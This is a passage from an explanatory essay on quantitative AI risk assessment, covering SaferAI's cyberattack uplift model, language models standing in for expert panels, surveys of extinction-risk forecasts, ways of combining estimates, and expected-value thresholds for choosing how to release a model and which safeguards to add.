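| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Harm per success | $1m | 1.2 | $1.2m |
| Expected harm per year | $20m | 3.5 | $70m |

No quantity rises by more than half, but the total more than triples, and the marginal risk is about $50 million a year. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts had overestimated every factor by 20%, the total would be about twice what it should be.

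The harm figures in the release example could come from a calculation like this one. If the relevant attacks would cost society $800 million a year without the model, multiplying that cost by 3.5 would add $2,000 million, the harm from open release when uplift is high. Multiplying it by 1.06 would add about $50 million, the harm when uplift is low.

The last step accounts for the experts' uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. One draw might have 110 groups making 12 attempts each, with a 2% chance of success and $0.9 million of harm per success, for a total of $24 million. Another might have 180 groups making 20 attempts each, with a 4% chance of success and $1.5 million of harm per success, for a total of $216 million.

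The spread of these totals reflects how unsure the experts are about the average annual harm, not how much the harm could vary from one year to the next. SaferAI expects the method to underestimate risk where a rare attack could do enormous damage, and recommends modelling such attacks separately. Murray and colleagues add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losing more than a given amount. Decision-makers can't get that chance from an average, but they could read it from Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

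### Results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The main cause among the four quantities varied by scenario. In some scenarios AI mostly added attacks, and in others it mostly made them more successful or more damaging.

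Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time would hinder these attackers rather than help them. But part of the fall was a side effect of the method. Some baseline ranges were very lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The two exceptions are therefore only weak evidence that AI was no use to those attackers.

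Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results can still help people compare risks and decide where to put defences, and that publishing specific figures lets other experts say exactly where they disagree.

### The benchmarks since October 2025

The results for "current" AI describe models that could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Newer models score much higher on Cybench. On a subset of 35 of its 40 puzzles, *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's own test results from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% and that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100%. *CT0* (2026), which used a different set-up and allowed three attempts, reports that the best system solved 28 of 33 puzzles, and concludes that scores on whole puzzles no longer separate the strongest models.

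BountyBench is harder to judge. *Antiproof* (2026) describes an AI system that detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws, or 96%. The best earlier result its developers knew of was 20%. They counted a flaw as detected if the system reported it correctly, but the original benchmark also has tasks in which the AI must exploit or repair a flaw, so the 96% can't simply replace the 12.5%. The flaws are also public, and some may have appeared in the underlying AI models' training data.

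Murray and colleagues partly prepared for this by also running every scenario for an AI that can reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. Expected harm was again much higher. Every quantity that depends on Cybench should now take its value from that run, and those that depend on BountyBench have probably moved a long way towards their values in that run. By the experts' own estimates, the October 2025 results therefore understate the risk from today's AI.

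The risk model is also already at its highest setting, so it gives the same result for an AI that can barely solve the hardest puzzle and one that solves it easily, even though the difference matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better at developing exploits than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that this was hard to see on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum. Cybench would now fail SaferAI's own requirement that a benchmark leave room for higher scores.

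Some newer tests still leave room for higher scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collected the best published scores as of August. They were 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, but about 70 on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, the best scores were only 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with a six-hour limit.

Switching to one of these means going back to the experts, because their estimates apply to particular tasks. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, that length would grow by at least half during a Delphi study of three or four months.

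### Language models as estimators

Speed is one reason to use language models in place of the experts. Murray and colleagues could check this substitution on the ransomware scenario, which the nine humans had also estimated. The language model's probabilities differed from the humans' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the formula multiplies the estimates together, the increase in total risk was much larger with the humans' estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the language model's estimates were similarly low in the other scenarios, the human panel would have produced higher totals for those too.

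The humans may also have been wrong. One gave a figure a third as large as the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty, as if a more capable AI would make no difference.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. These also stayed close to the humans on probabilities and diverged on the number of attackers and attempts, where Claude Opus 4.1 expected more uplift from highly capable AI. Both models' initial estimates of ransom size were well below the humans'. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had started from the product of these two figures, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the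 human median at every level. A human panel can also misread a question, but few researchers could reconvene one to check.

They also tested language models on questions with known answers, asking them to predict one AI agent's score on a benchmark from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This task is easier than estimating how many criminals would take up a new tool, because the models were given comparable scores. Even so, the models' ranges contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

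Giving a language model several roles to play adds less variety than it seems to. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points when the same AI model played different roles, and by 4.8 when different AI models played the same role. Five specialists simulated by one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than a panel of five. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that disagreement between AI models is a better guide to uncertainty than disagreement between roles.

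### Faults in the risk model

Better estimators would not fix the risk model's omissions. SaferAI says that its choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before, and that modelling each one in detail meant covering fewer. An entirely new kind of attack is especially hard to model, because its baseline is zero and multiplying zero by any uplift factor still gives zero. Within the scenarios, the model also leaves out causes that the analyst has not thought of. An OR gate usually includes a small "leak" probability for these, much like Kaplan and Garrick's line N + 1, but SaferAI set it to zero to keep the calculation simple.

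Other omissions raise the estimate. Murray and colleagues assume that defenders do not improve their defences in response to AI, and that attackers have complete access to the AI system. The second assumption means that their model describes an open release. To compare open release with other options, a developer would need to add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the restrictions. In the release example, safeguards cut the harm in the high-uplift state from 2,000 to 440, a factor of 0.22. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of 2025, but they suggest adding it as safeguards improve.

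The formula also treats its four main quantities as independent, although more criminals will presumably attempt an attack that has become more likely to work. Suppose the invented case has two equally likely futures. In one, AI is very useful to criminals, and 200 groups attack with a 4% chance of success. In the other, 60 groups attack with a 2% chance. The averages are still 130 groups and 3%, so the formula still gives $70 million, but the expected harm is $83 million because the high values occur together. If defenders responded to heavy losses by spending more on security, the formula could instead overestimate the harm.

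A subtler error arises when the estimates for different steps assume different mechanisms. Suppose attackers can get into a network in two ways. Deceiving an employee works 60% of the time but gives them so little access that the next step works only 10% of the time. Exploiting a flaw in a server works 10% of the time but gives the next step a 60% chance of working. Both routes have a 6% chance overall. An expert who thinks of the employee at the first step and the server at the second will answer 60% both times, and the product will be 36%, which is wrong for both routes. SaferAI's simulation takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, so it does not mix different experts' assumptions, but a single expert can still switch routes between questions. The risk of this error grows as the analyst divides an attack into more steps.

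One remedy is to ask experts for the total directly, as forecasters usually do with the risk of extinction. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its work, argues that this would be more accurate because experts can allow for factors the formula leaves out, such as attackers crowding into a profitable type of crime. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. The commenter counters that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the formula hides this disagreement because it uses the organisers' view. SaferAI answers that the experts may instead have had different scenarios in mind, and that a direct question makes this worse. It cites older research in favour of breaking questions down, but concedes that the findings may not apply to its kind of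 model. It has lacked the time and money to try both approaches, and hopes eventually to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

The question of accuracy is therefore open. But a defender can't use a single total to decide which step to obstruct, and a detailed model can help with that even when its total is wrong. The US nuclear regulator published its first study of this kind in 1975. Critics disputed the probabilities, and in 1979 the regulator rejected part of the findings. But the study had traced most of the risk of an accident to seemingly minor events, while regulators had been concentrating on catastrophic failures. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, developed through minor events of that kind.

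## Judging how far the probabilities can be trusted

The 20% chance of high uplift in the release example is an assumption. A real developer would need a source for the figure, and how far to trust it depends on that source. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish three bases for a probability: records of similar events, a theory from which to calculate it, and the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

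### Records, theories and judgement

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident well from records of how often similar drivers have crashed. They have to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so.

Human extinction has never happened, so we can't estimate its probability by counting past cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extending a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's technology, and people are worried about later technology.

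A theory can make up for missing records if its parts have been tested. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some have tried to estimate the computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find this much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of the AI.

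The baselines in SaferAI's cyberattack model draw partly on records, but the uplift figures are expert judgement, and the total can be no more reliable than those figures.

### What the experts have said

For extinction, then, we can rely only on judgement, and researchers have collected a lot of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey took place in autumn 2023, so the answers show what respondents thought then. About 15% of those contacted took part.

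Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Others gave the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The second set of answers should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but with 1,321 answers to the first version and 661 to the second, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

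Other wordings made more difference. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with examples of the odds of unlikely events. They think their own respondents would be less easily swayed, but don't rule out a similar effect.

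The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band. The slightly different wording and more than two further years of AI progress may have affected the answers, but people who choose to attend such an event are also not a representative sample. Individual researchers disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

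In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants wrote forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

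Four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already thought and were unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. The two groups may also have been unusual. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange possibilities.

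The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the participants spent eight weeks on the problem, and the median skeptic worked 80 hours. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best events they found would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups.

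Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

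More recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a round from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. For a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, experts gave 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%.

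### Checking the forecasters

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Anyone can check this for a weather forecaster, who makes hundreds of forecasts a year and soon learns the results.

Forecasts of a one-off catastrophe cannot be checked this way. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, another gives 0.1%, and the century passes safely. The first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so it favours the second by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, which is too little to settle their disagreement. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to assess the forecasts.

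One way round this is to put more trust in long-range forecasts from people who did well on questions that have already been settled. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

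Although this seems to favor the experts, who were also the more worried group, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. People who did well on the short-run questions were as worried about the long run as people who did badly. The record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%.

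Later forecasts of AI progress have had mixed results. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Forecasts about mathematics have differed between surveys. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected it to take about 27 years before AI could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. These two forecasts are not directly comparable because only the second counts substantial help.

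Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record would not show that a forecaster's probabilities for rare events can be trusted. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing.

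These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, around a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. A tournament of that size would be large but possible. It would still test the forecasters on ordinary rare events, though, and someone who predicts dam failures well may not be able to predict whether people will lose control of an AI.

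### Combining the estimates

When experts disagree, an analyst usually combines their figures, and the method of combining them can change the decision. Suppose three experts put the chance of high uplift in the release example at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean, their sum divided by three, is 3.7%. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 1%. Safeguards are better than open release when the chance is above 1.3%, so the developer should use them if it relies on the arithmetic mean and leave them out if it relies on the geometric mean.

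Either the arithmetic or the geometric mean can be justified. If one of the three experts understands the situation correctly and the developer can't tell which, each has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the arithmetic mean is appropriate. If all three are roughly estimating the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is the better guess. Low estimates barely affect the arithmetic mean. If the most optimistic expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 3.7%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.2%.

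This choice also affects published estimates. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates agreed that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

The median of the three figures is also 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but this is evidence about the short-run questions. Combining answers also doesn't remove a bias that everyone on the panel shares.

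None of these averages suits experts who each hold separate evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) considers two experts who give 15% and 20%. If both started from even odds and looked at independent evidence, each found evidence against the danger, and Bayes' theorem combines their figures into 4.2%, which is lower than either. But if both had started from 1%, each must have found strong evidence of danger, and the combined probability would be about 81%. An analyst who knows only the 15% and the 20% can't tell which calculation applies. Experts on extinction have mostly read the same arguments, so it would be a mistake to count each expert's estimate as new evidence.

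A developer with a panel's answers should work out its decision using more than one of these methods. If the choice changes, as it does here, the developer should say so rather than report only the average.

### Whether to state a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on extinction probabilities. Part of their argument concerns legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason, and a panel's median estimate is a poor reason if the panel can't explain how it reached that number. They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters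 to give higher estimates.

They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They object only to using forecasts in public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies, so the developer in the release example could keep using them.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy, partly because they let others track who has been right. A more basic reply is that both acting and not acting imply a view of the probability, so nobody can avoid taking one. Suppose the developer says the chance of high uplift is unknowable and releases the model openly. If it accepts the harm figures and wants the best result on average, that choice makes sense only if the chance is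 below 1.3%. The developer has relied on a probability without stating it, so nobody can challenge it.

The same applies to a government that leaves AI development alone. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can be confident that restrictions would be unnecessary, and would probably increase the risk of extinction, if nobody can estimate that risk. The commenter adds that a policy ought to do some good whether the risk is high or negligible. This criticism seems fair. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof, but that principle is about who should have to justify a policy and gives no reason to think the risk is low.

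But the reply doesn't justify a precise figure. In the release example, safeguards are the best option on average if the chance of high uplift is between 1.3% and about 55%. A developer that chooses them for that reason has shown only that it thinks the chance is in that range, and it might have no opinion about where. A developer that chooses limited release because its worst outcome is the least bad has not implied any probability. So the reply shows that a decision-maker can't stay neutral by refusing to discuss probability, but it doesn't show that a median of 3% is reliable enough to multiply by billions of lives.

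Even someone who trusts the surveys' figures needs to know how an action would change the risk, and most of the surveys collected only estimates of how large the risk is. Another commenter on the essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. A forecaster who was sure that people would deflect it could truthfully put the chance of extinction at almost zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The 2026 panel's figures of 2% and 10% are more useful here because they depend on how fast AI advances, but they don't show what any particular policy would achieve.

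### A test for an estimate

In a comment on Gary Marcus's blog, the researcher Aryeh Englander argues that a probability of doom matters only in relation to specific decisions, and that the first step is to find the thresholds at which those decisions would change.

The next step is to find out whether anyone has compared the same source's estimates for events of the same kind with what happened. If someone has, and the usual error is too small to move this estimate across the threshold, the estimate is good enough to use in a calculation.

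If nobody has checked, the estimate may still support a range, as long as the evidence sets both a lower and an upper limit. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. An observer who has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, might guess that the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence establishes only that the chance is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides don't. Lohn recommends asking experts how likely they think a catastrophe is, and also how strong the evidence is for and against one.

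Sometimes the ends of the range depend mainly on who answered and how the question was worded. The estimate then supports neither a calculation nor a useful range. It does show that informed people can't rule the harm out, which may be reason enough to look for better evidence.

| Estimate | Basis | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a ransomware attack on a hospital | Insurers' records over several years | A calculation |
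| Attackers' success rate with current AI | Some records, plus a small expert panel's judgement of uplift | A range |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Judgement, with medians of 0.38% and 3% from two groups in one tournament | Neither |

These classifications can change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. When losses grow that fast, older records may support only a range of estimates for next year. A trial with vetted users could provide data to narrow such a range.

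The chance of high uplift in the release example belongs in the middle row. If evidence put it between 5% and 40%, release with safeguards would have the highest expected value across that range, and the developer would not need to settle whether 20% was correct. If the lower end were 0.5%, the range would include the 1.3% threshold, and the developer could no longer use expected value alone to choose between release with safeguards and open release.

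## Comparing responses by expected value

The 1.3% threshold between open release and release with safeguards and the options' expected values at a 20% chance of high uplift both follow directly from the table of net values.

To get the expected values, the developer multiplies each option's net value in the low-uplift state by 0.8 and its net value in the high-uplift state by 0.2, then adds the results. The figures are in millions of dollars.

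| Option | Low uplift (80%) | High uplift (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open release | 280 | −320 | −40 |
| Release with safeguards | 264 | −20 | 244 |
| Limited release to vetted users | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release with safeguards has an expected value 114 higher than limited release. Open release has the best outcome in the more likely state, but a one-in-five chance of losing 1,600 outweighs that advantage.

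### Switching probabilities

If *p* is the chance of high uplift, the expected values are:

- open release: 350 − 1,950*p*
- release with safeguards: 330 − 430*p*
- limited release: 150 − 100*p*

Open release and safeguards have equal expected value when *p* = 20/1,520, or 1.3%. Safeguards and limited release have equal expected value when *p* = 180/330, or 54.5%. Open release is therefore best below 1.3%, safeguards between 1.3% and 54.5%, and limited release above 54.5%. Withholding is never best, because limited release dominates it.

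Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives threshold probabilities for treating a patient who may have a disease. In the simplest case, where no test is available, treatment is the better choice when the chance of disease is above *H*/(*H* + *B*), where *H* is how much the treatment would harm a healthy patient and *B* is how much it would help a sick one. Safeguards resemble a treatment with an *H* of 20, the loss if uplift is low, and a *B* of 1,500, the gain if uplift is high, so the threshold is again 20/1,520.

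A threshold is often more useful than a point estimate because the developer only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Three advisers who put the chance of high uplift at 4%, 15% and 45% should all recommend safeguards, because all three estimates are above the threshold.

The same arithmetic gives the loss from a wrong choice. Using safeguards when uplift turns out to be low is 20 worse than open release, while open release when uplift turns out to be high is 1,500 worse than using safeguards. The threshold between these two options is low because the second mistake is so much worse. The choice between safeguards and limited release matters much less near the 54.5% threshold. If the true chance of high uplift were 60%, using safeguards instead of limited release would lower expected value by only 18.

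Thresholds also depend on which options exist. A developer that had no working safeguards would switch from open release to limited release at 10.8%.

### The case for expected utility

Someone who makes thousands of similar bets will usually end up close to the average, but the developer releases this model only once. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published an argument for expected utility that does not rely on repetition. They proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

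- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% is the same in both gambles.

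Each condition looks like a consistency requirement. For example, someone who violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up back at A with less money. The axioms don't require maximising expected dollars, because the utility scale can give a lost dollar more weight than a gained one.

Critics who think people may reasonably care about risk itself reject independence. Their best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing. The player can have $1 million on each of the other eleven tickets, or $5 million on ten of them and nothing on the last. Most people take the chance of $5 million. The second choice is the same except that tickets 1 to 89 now pay $1 million whatever the player chooses. Most people now prefer the certain $1 million. This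 switch violates independence, because in each choice tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under both options.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a guaranteed million, so the outcomes are not the same. But a theorist who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any choice look consistent. People who reject independence, however, may make plans that they later refuse to carry out, or turn down free information.

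Risk-weighted expected utility, an alternative proposed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lets a person give extra weight to worse outcomes. An option with two possible outcomes is worth the utility of the worse one plus a fraction of the gap between them. In expected utility, that fraction is the probability of the better outcome. A cautious person might use the square of that probability, so that an 80% chance counts as 64%. If utility is measured in dollars, release with safeguards is then worth −100 + 0.64 × 430, or 175, and limited release is worth 114. The developer would choose limited release only if it counted the 80% chance as less than about 45%, so a moderate departure from independence does not change this decision.

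Completeness is also disputed. The patients' group rejected it by refusing to weigh cancelled operations against programmers' saved hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. Most ask only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the conditions that rationality does require.

### Risk aversion

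Within expected utility theory, a risk-averse person is someone for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A common formula for this is exponential utility,

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/*R*),

where *R* is the person's risk tolerance. It is roughly the largest sum for which the person would accept an even chance of winning that sum or losing half of it. A smaller *R* means more aversion to risk.

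To express the result in dollars, the developer can calculate each option's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that it would value just as highly:

CE = −*R* × ln(Σ P(*s*) × e^(−*v*(*s*)/*R*)).

For release with safeguards at a tolerance of $200 million, the two exponential terms are e^(−330/200) = 0.192 and e^(100/200) = 1.649. Their weighted average is 0.4834, and −200 × ln(0.4834) is about 145. The last column of the table shows the chance of high uplift above which limited release is the better choice.

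| Risk tolerance | Safeguards worth | Limited release worth | Limited release better above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No risk aversion | 244 | 130 | 54.5% |
| $200 million | 145 | 126 | 24% |
| $100 million | 56 | 120 | 8% |

Limited release barely loses value because its two outcomes, 150 and 50, are close together and both positive. The two options are equally good at a risk tolerance of about $167 million. Below that, the developer should choose limited release. The advisers who said 4%, 15% and 45% would no longer agree at either level of risk aversion in the table.

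Such a low risk tolerance is hard to justify for society as a whole. With exponential utility and a tolerance of $100 million, a decision-maker would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing $70 million, no matter how much it could win. A small company might have to behave like this because the loss could bankrupt it. A country can spread the loss over its whole population, so it doesn't have this reason to refuse. A developer that claims to act for society but chooses limited release because of risk aversion may be protecting itself.

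### Choosing among mitigations

Release with safeguards covers many combinations of measures, and the developer also has to decide how strict to make them. In the table, the safeguards cost 60 in lost benefits and remove 344 of expected harm, or $5.70 of harm per dollar. Suppose stricter filters would raise the cost to 100 and the expected harm removed to 374. The extra 40 would remove only 30 of additional harm, leaving society worse off by 10 than with the original filters, even though the safeguards would still remove an average of $3.70 of harm per dollar. The developer should spend each additional dollar where it removes the most harm, and stop when it would remove less than a dollar's worth.

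How much risk a measure removes depends on which other measures are already in place. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the same attacks defeat both filters, the second adds no protection and 20% still get through.

In the release example, the existing safeguards leave expected harm of 96. A second filter that stopped 80% of this harm would remove 77, but one that missed the same attacks as the first would remove nothing. If the second filter cost 30, it would have to stop at least 31% of the remaining harm to be worth adding. The developer can find out whether it does only by testing it on attacks that have already got past the first filter.

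Independence is a risky assumption here because attackers look for methods that defeat every filter at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* criticises some safety cases for similarly assuming that their separate arguments are independent. It also points out that if one AI capability enables a set of attacks, developers can reduce the risk from all of them with a mitigation aimed at that capability.

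### Forecasts with and without safeguards

For biological weapons, researchers have asked experts how much mitigations would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do, and under assumptions about mitigations.

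The median expert's estimate started at 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with two kinds of mitigation also in place. Developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material would have to screen their customers and orders.

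On these figures, the mitigations would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. Reducing the annual chance of such an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. A government would also need to know what the mitigations cost to decide whether to require them.

The two kinds of mitigation obstruct different steps, so a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards does not also get an order past a DNA company. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends both on the grounds that no single measure is enough. However, the 0.4% estimate assumes both are in place, so it can't show how much either would achieve alone.

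Later evidence makes the forecasts harder to interpret. The experts had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

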